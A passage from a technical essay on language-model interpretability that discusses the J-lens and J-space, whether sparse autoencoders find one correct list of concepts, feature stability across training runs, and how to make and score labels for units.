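Here h_(ℓ, t) is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_(final, t′) is the stream after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix showing how much each number in h_(final, t′) changes per unit change in each number in h_(ℓ, t). The average runs over positions in 1,000 texts. W_U is the model's matrix for turning the final stream into a score for every token, "norm" is the rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to say. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token.

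Averaging separates what an activation stands for from what the model does with it in one text. Suppose a push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of ten texts. The same push raises "eight" by 4 in the one text about counting legs and does not change it in the other nine. "Eight" rises more than "spider" in the text about legs, but the average increase across all ten texts is 2 for "spider" and 0.4 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

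An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the residual stream, which assumes that every layer represents information the same way the final layer does. It works nearly as well in late layers, but its output for earlier layers is often meaningless.

There are more J-lens vectors than the stream has dimensions, so if every combination counted, any activation might qualify. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations of the form

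c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c at least 0

where the v's are any k J-lens vectors and k is usually no more than 25. As a small example, take a plane with three word vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays. The nearest point to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), so (3, 0) is its J-space part and (0, 1) is the remainder. If k is 2, the whole plane belongs to the J-space and nothing is left over. The boundary thus depends on k, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is somewhat arbitrary.

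### What the J-space does

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" ranked high in the J-lens reading just before the answer. Replacing the soccer vector with the one for rugby made Claude answer "Rugby". This is a weak test of the theory, because they had chosen the vectors for their effect on what the model says. The vectors' other functions did not follow from how they were chosen.

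In a test of control, Claude was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Midway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although Claude wrote neither. Instructions to ignore a topic were less effective. The topic appeared in the readings less often than when Claude had to concentrate on it, but more often than when the prompt did not mention it.

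The reasoning experiments used questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing the spider vector with the ant vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer on 70% of 50 questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "eight", and that the swaps didn't work simply because the spider vector contains some of "eight".

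A concept in a shared workspace should also serve many purposes. The same swap, replacing France with China, changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent as expected. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were weakly present in the J-space before the swap, especially numbers. The model may represent these in a form that the J-lens vectors do not match.

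These experiments leave open whether the J-space is special, since other directions for the same concepts might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations, and split it into its J-space part and the rest:

| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: answer follows the swap |
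|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the averaged vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part contained only about 6–7% of the averaged vector's variance in the naming test and 10–15% in the two-step questions, yet it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest of the vector had much of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers.

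The same fact can also affect a model's behaviour without passing through the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in that language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. *J-Space*, an introduction to the method, describes this as two routes for using one fact. An atlas of roles would record this difference, which an atlas of directions might omit by listing "Spanish" only once.

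Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. Under the strongest version of this test, it got almost none of the two-step questions right, and it did worse than Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. Its scores on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, perhaps because the written steps replaced those it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

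Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible thinking relies on the J-space and that automatic processing doesn't need it. The targeted swaps support this better than the removal experiment does. Removing the J-space also lowered performance on a trivia test, although they class recalling a fact in one step as automatic, and they admit that they cannot predict which tasks need the J-space. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those the model can still do after the removal, but then its ability to do them would no longer be evidence for the theory.

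The weights provide separate evidence that many parts of the model read these vectors. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it did not similarly amplify the output vectors of single neurons. A small set of attention heads also passes J-space content between positions. In one experiment, the researchers added a J-lens vector to the user's message and asked Claude whether it noticed an implanted thought. Switching off the top 1% of these heads reduced how often Claude named the concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its most likely next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

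### What the lens misses

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in a model's activations. Most of what the model represents lies outside it, and much of that concerns syntax and bookkeeping. For example, Claude uses a character count to break lines, but the count appears in J-lens readings only when someone asks about it. An atlas of the J-space alone would have no entry for the count as Claude ordinarily uses it.

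The lens also names only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Gurnee and colleagues offer an extension for longer phrases but think it needs improvement. The lens's output is an unstructured list, so it could contain "dog", "cat" and "chased" without showing which animal chased the other.

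Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Early layers may hold nothing that the model could report, or they may hold it in a form that the average derivative cannot translate. The R-lens, a variant that *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides for several models, gives cleaner readings there, so some of the noise comes from the original lens. The R-lens leaves the model's normal computation unchanged but calculates the derivatives with RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used to find neuron circuits.

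Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a further improvement, the J++ lens. The original lens gives every position equal weight, including positions whose derivatives are mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate average for each cluster and combines the averages with learned weights, which mainly discard the bad clusters. It also uses the R-lens derivatives and filters out spurious words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. The learned weights restore some of the freedom that worried Sutter and colleagues, but far less than a neural network has, because the result is still a single linear map for each layer.

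Anthropic also invited outside researchers to comment on the J-space, including Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results. But he considers the J-lens only an approximation to it, because he sees no reason for a model's concepts to match its vocabulary one to one. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and to report others that are not there. He also points out that it finds the variables in a computation (the representations, in Marr's terms) but not the steps that connect them (the procedure).

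Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They found similar but weaker effects for reporting a concept and holding it in mind, and confirmed the results on multilingual prompts. The experiments on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If the vectors for France and Paris are closely related, a swap can succeed without the model taking two steps. The evidence that the J-space carries intermediate reasoning is therefore much stronger for Claude than for models in general.

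### A character as a role

Roles can cover much more than a single word. In 2026, Lu and colleagues described the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates the helpful Assistant a chat model plays by default from the other characters it can play. The axis is the difference between the model's mean activations when it plays the Assistant and when it plays many other characters. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found that models represent the Assistant with much the same machinery they use for human and fictional characters.

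An atlas of directions could also list this axis, but the vector would be valid for only one model. A role atlas would list "how far the model is acting as the Assistant", along with the procedure for finding the axis in any chat model. This entry could help predict the model's tone, refusals and advice. It would not explain any of them in detail, and a low value would not show which other character the model was playing.

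The J-lens shows in more detail what changes when a model is trained to be the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude and the base model it was trained from a prompt in which a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. At that point in the user's message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in Claude, but "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model. When Claude played another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the start of its turn, but not in the base model. The Assistant's view thus seems to persist to some extent even while Claude is playing someone else.

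### Brevity, portability and location

Descriptions of functional roles are short. The program for the champagne question computes two things, a country and an answer, whereas Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for a similar question about Dallas. Faithfulness alone is not a reason to prefer the shorter description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which defines an interpretation as an abstraction of a circuit, notes that every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. A role description is useful because it omits detail, so its entry should record how often the description's predictions fail.

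Researchers can also test for the same role in another model. For example, they could try the champagne and sushi exchanges on any model that answers both questions. The J-lens also takes little computation. Nanda's team needed only 25 short texts for Qwen. Neuronpedia demonstrates the lens on a Qwen model with the spider question.

The resulting lists still depend on each model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases. Nanda's team found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" often appeared in the readings of ambiguous sentences, and that steering against them made the model less likely to recognise puns and wordplay. Nanda suspects that English-language models have something similar, but that the lens cannot show it because those models have no single token for it. Two models could therefore share a role that appears in only one of their lists.

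The main thing a catalogue of functional roles leaves out is location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a program and a network agree under every corresponding intervention, this doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Researchers have to add an alignment, which assigns a separate block of the network's variables to each variable in the program. Even an alignment would not identify a separate set of neurons for the J-space. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, observe in their commentary that the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else.

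An engineer who wants to change a model needs to know where it carries out a role. They cannot choose which weights to edit just from knowing that the model works out the country before the capital. Further training could also move the role to other parts of the model, and an edit based on the old location would then fail even though the entry was still true. An entry for "the country that the clue refers to" should therefore list, for each version of each model, the layer and rotation for which the exchanges worked and the share of exchanges that succeeded. Models that nobody has tested should have a blank.

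## Whether a model has one correct list of concepts

Researchers have made lists of neurons, directions, subcomponents and roles for the same kinds of model, and even two lists of directions can disagree. Many researchers have hoped that one list would turn out to be correct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a list canonical and require it to be unique, with no equally good alternatives; complete, with nothing the model represents left out; and atomic, with no unit that divides into smaller ones.

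If a model had one correct list of concepts, a safety team could in principle use it to establish that the model has no concept of, for example, hiding its reasoning from users. Without such a list, a concept missing from one list might appear in another, so its absence would not establish that the model lacks it.

### Missing entries and compound entries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call SAE stitching. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the small dictionary reconstructs it as (2, 0), a squared error of 1. Adding a feature that contributes (0, 1) removes the error, so this feature is novel, meaning that the small dictionary had no counterpart to it. Adding a near-copy of an existing feature contributes (2, 0) a second time and raises the error to 5, so such a feature can only replace the old one.

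They did this with eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small. The smallest had 768 features and the next had 1,536, of which 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these is active on the phrase "make sure". On texts where it was active, the smallest dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the dictionary that had the feature. The smallest dictionary was therefore missing some information altogether, not just describing it more coarsely. Every doubling in size lowered the overall error, which was still falling at 98,304 features, so there is no reason to think even the largest dictionary was complete.

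The features in a larger dictionary are less likely to be atomic, however, because a sparsity penalty favours one compound feature over two simple ones. To look for compounds, Leask and colleagues built a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder that learns to rebuild the directions in another dictionary instead of a model's activations. It had to rebuild each of 49,152 directions from about four entries in a list of 2,304. It split "Albert Einstein" into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

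These mixtures are not arbitrary. Given the labels of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the correct whole from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

This doesn't mean that an atlas should replace Einstein with the parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, another famous German physicist. Like the elephant in the earlier thought experiment, Einstein could be both a mixture of attributes and a concept the model uses to look up facts. The meta-SAE examines the geometry of the directions, and that geometry can't show whether later layers read the whole or the parts.

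A larger dictionary has fewer gaps but more compound entries than a smaller one. Leask and colleagues found no size that was right for every purpose, and they recommend trying several for each task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Uniqueness is easier to test, because it takes only a second run. A dictionary's weights start as random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept even the order of the training texts the same. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the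 same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%, and about 35% of features appeared in only one of nine runs. If two teams each published one of the Llama dictionaries as an atlas, fewer than a third of the entries in one would appear in the other.

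Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had good ones. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model could tell passages that activated the feature from those that didn't with 86.5% accuracy. Yet the feature it was matched with in the other run was active on fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

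The 30% figure depends on how the dictionaries are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew or used more features at once, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. A low figure may therefore come from a badly chosen setting.

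It also matters which features disappear from one run to the next. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels were more likely to mention fragments of words. Switching off some of the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

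The unstable features were not just noise, since together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses

(2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, −2/3, 2/3)

These directions are also perpendicular and of length 1, so either set can rebuild any activation in the region. But the highest cosine between directions from different sets is 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.7, the two runs count as sharing no features, although they have found the same region. One would expect this wherever a model stores something, such as the weekdays, as a plane or a curve. An atlas could then list the region as one entry instead of the axes that one run happened to find.

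Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers train dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes it partly to training that lets the encoder and decoder diverge, and reports much better agreement between seeds with a method that prevents this. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, kept the ones that recurred most, and trained a new dictionary from them. The new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

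Agreement between runs can also be misleading if they share a starting point. *Aligned Training* attributes the stability of one earlier design to a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities between its layers are weaker evidence than they appear.

Every entry in an atlas of directions should therefore have a reappearance rate. This need not require training 96 dictionaries. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features using six statistics from a single run, and a randomly chosen stable feature ranked above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time.

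### An argument that one list is correct

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives the most developed defence of a canonical list. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a list of M, and that the features occur in every combination and at varied strengths. It proves that no other list can describe all the activations using fewer than K features at a time. A list of fewer than M features would sometimes need at least 2K at a time.

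The paper compares this to inventing words. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every morning might coin "sidewalktree" to use one word instead of two. But to describe a tree in a field, they would need "sidewalktree" and a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", which is no better than having "tree" and "sidewalk". A compound is useful only if its parts rarely occur separately.

The theory also predicts that a dictionary too small to hold all the true features will contain the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will keep those and add rarer ones. The paper tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had matches in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of size 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text had 26–59% of their features in common,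 while principal components mostly had almost none in common.

The most surprising prediction is that broad features that split should reappear as the dictionary grows further. In one case, a feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered in the largest dictionaries. This drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest, which suggests that an overly strict sparsity limit causes much of the splitting.

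These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. The 70% concerns features common enough to appear in a small dictionary, and the 30% concerns all the features in a large one, most of which are rare. A model could have a core of concepts that nearly every dictionary finds and many rarer concepts that each training run divides differently. But nobody has shown that the theory holds inside a language model while it is predicting text, and its assumptions are strong. Real texts don't contain every combination of concepts. For example, a text about hash browns always involves potatoes. For nested concepts like these, the paper proves only that the entries are active on the right texts, and their directions can vary.

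### When the network grows

When the list consists of a model's neurons, researchers don't choose its size. Cammarata trained versions of his improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and could understand the neurons in all of them. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had many neurons for specific cars.

This resembles feature splitting but has a different cause, because Cammarata changed the network itself, while a researcher who enlarges a dictionary changes only the description of the network. An atlas of the small version with one car entry and an atlas of the large version with fifty could both be correct. Any one network has a single list of neurons, and how finely that list divides concepts is a property of the network and its capacity.

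That doesn't make the list canonical. A small network with one neuron for cars and another for open cargo beds could use both to tell a pickup from a saloon. An atlas of its neurons would be a fixed list, but it would have no entry for pickups. The experiment also used image models. In language models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token, as we would expect if their neurons were more specialised, but counting neurons doesn't show what any of them stands for.

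The pieces of weights that VPD finds come closer to a list whose length researchers don't choose, because their number barely changed as the available capacity varied. But Bushnaq and colleagues caution that calling such pieces a network's true mechanisms requires first accepting that true mechanisms exist outside toy models.

### Choosing the shortest description

If several lists describe a model equally well, a natural rule is to prefer the one that gives the shortest description. Length can be measured in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify something. Picking one entry from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), and picking one from a list of 16,000 takes about 14. Suppose describing a typical activation takes 40 active entries from the short list or 25 from the long one. The description then takes 40 × 10 = 400 bits with the short list and 25 × 14 = 350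 with the long one, so the long list looks better.

But this method also records the order of the active entries, which doesn't matter. Leaving it out changes the ranking, and adding the strength of each entry, at 8 bits apiece, changes it back:

| What the description records | 40 entries from 1,000 | 25 entries from 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in a particular order | 399 bits | 349 bits |
| Entries in no order | 238 bits | 265 bits |
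| Entries in no order, with strengths | 558 bits | 465 bits |

The list itself also takes bits to store. If each entry is a direction of 4,096 numbers at 8 bits each, the 15,000 extra entries take about 490 million bits. At a saving of 50 bits per token, the long list saves more than that after about 10 million tokens. The list's size matters to a person who has to learn what the entries mean, but a company that processes trillions of tokens could ignore it and would end up with an enormous list.

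A deeper disagreement is about whether to describe a model's activations or its computation. The numbers above are for activations. Someone who wants to explain the computation also has to count the connections between entries. A list that gives a short description of the activations may give a long one of the connections, as the list of attributes did in the thought experiment about animals. Bushnaq and colleagues hold that interpretability requires the shortest description, but they also ask what kind of description it should be.

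Until researchers agree on an answer, they can use description length to rule out some lists, but not to pick a single best one. They can reject a list if another is shorter, needs fewer active entries and is at least as accurate. The theorem about atomic features uses this kind of comparison. It treats the size of the list and the number of active entries separately, so researchers don't have to choose how many extra entries to accept in exchange for a shorter description.

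### Hierarchies

An atlas can also offer several levels of granularity instead of choosing one. In the nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE, for example, a reader can look up "mathematics" in a small dictionary or "algebra" in a larger one. Ordering features may also make them more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which each initial segment of an ordered feature list had to reconstruct the activation, which made separate runs agree better.

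The makers still choose the sizes of the levels. If the nested dictionaries have 1,000 and 16,000 features, a concept that would first appear in a dictionary of 4,000 ends up on the same level as much narrower ones. A strict tree also gives each concept only one parent, but some concepts need more. Penicillin, for example, belongs under both medicine and fungi.

Another approach is to leave the dictionary as it is and look for a hierarchy afterwards. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* did this by checking which features are active whenever another is, and found 114,762 parent–child pairs in one dictionary. One chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

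Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built a hierarchy from the labels instead. Their tool, Concept Explorer, covers 36,864 dictionary features from SmolLM2, a small open model. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and an embedding model turned the labels into vectors. The tool picks out landmarks, which are features whose labels are close to many others, and shows only these at the top level. Selecting a landmark shows its neighbours. One landmark for symbols and markers led to 20 features, including some for programming symbols and others for separators in lists.

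This is a good way to find things in a large atlas, and can turn up rare features a reader would not have thought to search for. But it is not evidence of how the model organises its concepts. The Gemma feature from the first section, which has two labels, would sit near inventions and news under one label and near import statements under the other, even though the model had not changed. The user also chooses how many landmarks each level has.

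### Carrying one atlas to other models

If different models learn much the same concepts, one good atlas could serve them all. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) tried this by carrying a labelled Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B over to three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on the same 500,000 passages and recorded how strongly each Gemma feature and each Llama neuron responded to each passage. They then found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of responses. This expresses every Llama neuron as a mixture of labelled Gemma features, so a search for "chess" in the Gemma atlas leads to Llama neurons that are active on chess commentary.

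To test the searches, they took 454 neurons with reliable descriptions, generated texts that activated each one, and used the Gemma features active on those texts as the query. The right neuron nearly always ranked first, and the average of 1/rank was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The test was easier than it sounds, because the score they give for random guessing, 0.0147, implies that each neuron was ranked against only the other 453 rather than all 14,336 in its layer.

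Steering was less reliable. In the earlier layers tested, adding a translated concept produced less than a tenth of the possible increase in on-topic replies, compared with about 30% in layer 30, close to the output.

The experiment shows that the two models have a lot in common, but not that the Gemma atlas is the right list for either. Puri and colleagues ran the search test with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and both scored 0.97, so the test doesn't show which granularity is correct. The rotation also describes everything in Llama in terms of Gemma's features, so a concept that only Llama had would appear as a mixture of other concepts, or not at all. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the models have comparable concepts. An atlas transferred this way is a quick first draft for a new model, and its entries need testing in that model.

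### Fixing the list in advance

Researchers at the company Guide Labs work in the opposite order, writing the list of concepts first and then training models to represent them. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes how they made a list of 33,732 concepts. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model tag each passage with its topics, purpose and style. This produced 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning. The researchers discarded 17,443 incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged those with similar names and descriptions.

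If a model learned to use concepts that its makers had assigned to its parts, much of the dispute about the correct list would disappear. The makers would know which part stands for "orbital mechanics" because they had chosen it, much as programmers know what the variables they named stand for.

The list still depends on many judgements. Monson and colleagues tried between 100 and 100,000 groups. Two standard statistical measures of cluster quality disagreed about the best number, so the team relied on a language model's ratings of how well the tags in each group belonged together. These ratings levelled off between 60,000 and 80,000 groups. The team then merged similar groups until the most similar ones left seemed different enough, at about 35,000 concepts. One example group combines "frozen planet", "icy satellites" and "interstellar ice diffusion", which might suit a general reader but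 not an astronomer. The team report that about 97% of the concepts assigned to passages were successful, but they counted any score of at least 2 out of 5 as a success. They also accept that some concepts overlap or contain others.

The list describes texts, so it doesn't show which concepts are in models trained without it. A model trained with it may also need concepts that aren't on it. With Guide Labs' approach, an auditor can be certain about the assigned concepts but would still have to search for the others with the methods used on ordinary models.

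### What would settle the question

Researchers could settle much of this question by building many lists of concepts for one layer of a language model, varying the random seed, the dictionary size and the training texts. They would then measure what share of the layer's effect on the output comes from units that recur across the lists. Simply counting the recurring units would give too much weight to rare ones that hardly affect the output. If the share approached 100% as training improved, and broad features that had split into narrower ones reappeared in larger dictionaries, that would be strong evidence for one correct list.

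Units that recur within one method should also match those from a method that works differently, such as VPD, because every dictionary with the same sparsity penalty might form the same misleading compounds. Swapping one unit for another should change the model's answers as the list predicts. All the methods would first have to pass a test on small networks with known concepts, since a failure to agree might otherwise come from flaws in the methods.

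Two lists of a model's concepts could be equally accurate, equally short by any reasonable measure and equally good at predicting the effects of interventions, yet have entries that don't match even after we allow for different axes in the same region. If researchers kept finding such pairs as methods improved, neither list would be the one correct list, and we would choose between them for convenience, as we choose between a map of postal districts and a map of parishes. Present evidence suggests an intermediate case, in which most dictionaries find certain common concepts but there is no agreed way to divide the rest.

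## How to test whether an entry's label is right

Most readers will know the units in an atlas by their labels. A label amounts to a prediction about when a unit is active or what it does, so researchers can test it. But some common tests give high scores to labels that would mislead a reader.

### How a label is made

Researchers usually run the model on a large collection of texts, record where a unit is active, and show some of those passages to a second language model, which writes a short description. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of such descriptions, traces this method to the OpenAI project that described the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

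The label depends on which passages the second model is given. If they include only the unit's strongest activations, the label may leave out what the unit does the rest of the time. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used 10 million tokens of text, sorted each unit's activations into ten bands by strength, and gave Llama 3.1 70B four passages from each band. The label also depends on which model writes it. According to *DECODE* (2026), different models often write contradictory descriptions of the same dictionary feature, and there is no correct answer to compare them with. Delisle and Tan had a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write descriptions and test the other's.

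A single description of a unit with several triggers tends to be vague. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several AI agents to write a separate label for each meaning of a neuron. The first agent lists every pattern it can find in the texts that activate the neuron most. A second breaks the list into single conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. One neuron might end up with a group about causes and another about prepositions. A final agent revises the label for each group, using a record of how well earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations. The scores levelled off within five rounds. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B.

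NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in the same family of models rarely write two unrelated concepts. The results differ because NeuronScope counts the kinds of text that activate a neuron, and its first agent is designed to keep every plausible pattern.

### Scoring a label

Researchers score labels in several ways, usually with another language model as the evaluator:

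| Test | What the evaluator does | What a high score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Guesses from the label whether a text activates the unit | Mistakes on texts that resemble the activating ones |
| Simulation | Guesses the unit's activation on every token | Triggers that are rare in the test texts |
| Intruder test | Finds the one text in five that does not activate the unit, without seeing a label | Whether the atlas's label is right |
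| Generation | Writes new texts that fit the label, which researchers then run through the model | Triggers that the label leaves out |
| Effect on output | Predicts from the label what changes when researchers strengthen or remove the unit | When the unit is normally active |

Simulation is the most widely used test, and it is demanding. In the OpenAI project, only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had labels that produced a correlation of 0.8 between simulated and actual activations. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may also partly reflect the evaluator's skill at spotting patterns.

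A label can be too narrow or too broad, and some scores detect only one of these faults. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits all three pictures that activate the neuron, so its recall is 100%. But only three of the six pictures it fits activate the neuron, so its precision is 50%. The label "dog" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%.

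A typical atlas entry shows the texts that activate a unit most, and checking a label against them measures only recall. The label "animal" can fit every example even if the unit responds only to some animals. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar case, a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the test texts, the label "Tom" gets a perfect score. In the paper's comparison of labels with exact rules for when a feature should be active, about half the labels were almost perfect and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

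Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by spoiling correct labels. They made a label too narrow by removing half the examples it covered, or too broad by adding extra ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five scores passed both tests. These included the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the correlation between predicted and real activations. But the correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, as the OpenAI project had done.

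### Rare units and false alarms

Precision is especially hard to measure for rare units, such as the neuron in the earlier example that fires on one passage in 1,000. If an evaluator using the label is right 95% of the time, whether or not the unit is active, we would expect these results in a million texts:

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator predicts activity | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
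| Evaluator predicts no activity | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1.9% of the texts the evaluator picks out activate the unit, yet the same evaluator would score 95% on a test with 50 active and 50 inactive texts. In general,

precision = tr / (tr + f(1 − r))

where r is the share of texts that activate the unit, t is the share of those that the evaluator recognises, and f is the share of inactive texts it wrongly picks out. For half of its picks to be right in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A test with 50 inactive texts can't show this. Even if the evaluator made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could easily be 5%. It would take about 3,000 random inactive texts without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

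If the label is "deception", some of the 49,950 false alarms may be harmless texts that the evaluator misjudged. Others may be deceptive texts that don't activate the unit, which can happen because of feature absorption. A safety team relying on the unit would miss those texts.

One improvement is to use inactive texts that are harder to tell apart from active ones. Delisle and Tan included texts that activate a different feature with a similar direction, which would expose the label "sport" as too broad for a unit that responds to tennis. Generating texts from the label measures precision more directly, because every text is supposed to fit the label, however rarely the unit activates. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), texts written to fit one Neuronpedia label, about web development instructions, did not activate the feature at all, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.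 Another feature seemed to respond to third-person singular verbs but turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles.

### What triggers a unit and what it causes

All these results are about what activates a unit. A label for what the unit causes can be quite different, as with the neuron that is active on password cracking and the Gospels but promotes "John".

The two labels can differ because the architecture doesn't require a neuron's reading and writing weights to match. A difference is often useful, since the model's task is to predict what comes next. For example, a unit that is active inside an open bracket might promote the closing bracket. The labels of dictionary features can differ in the same way, as with the one that detects "short" but also writes "starts with S".

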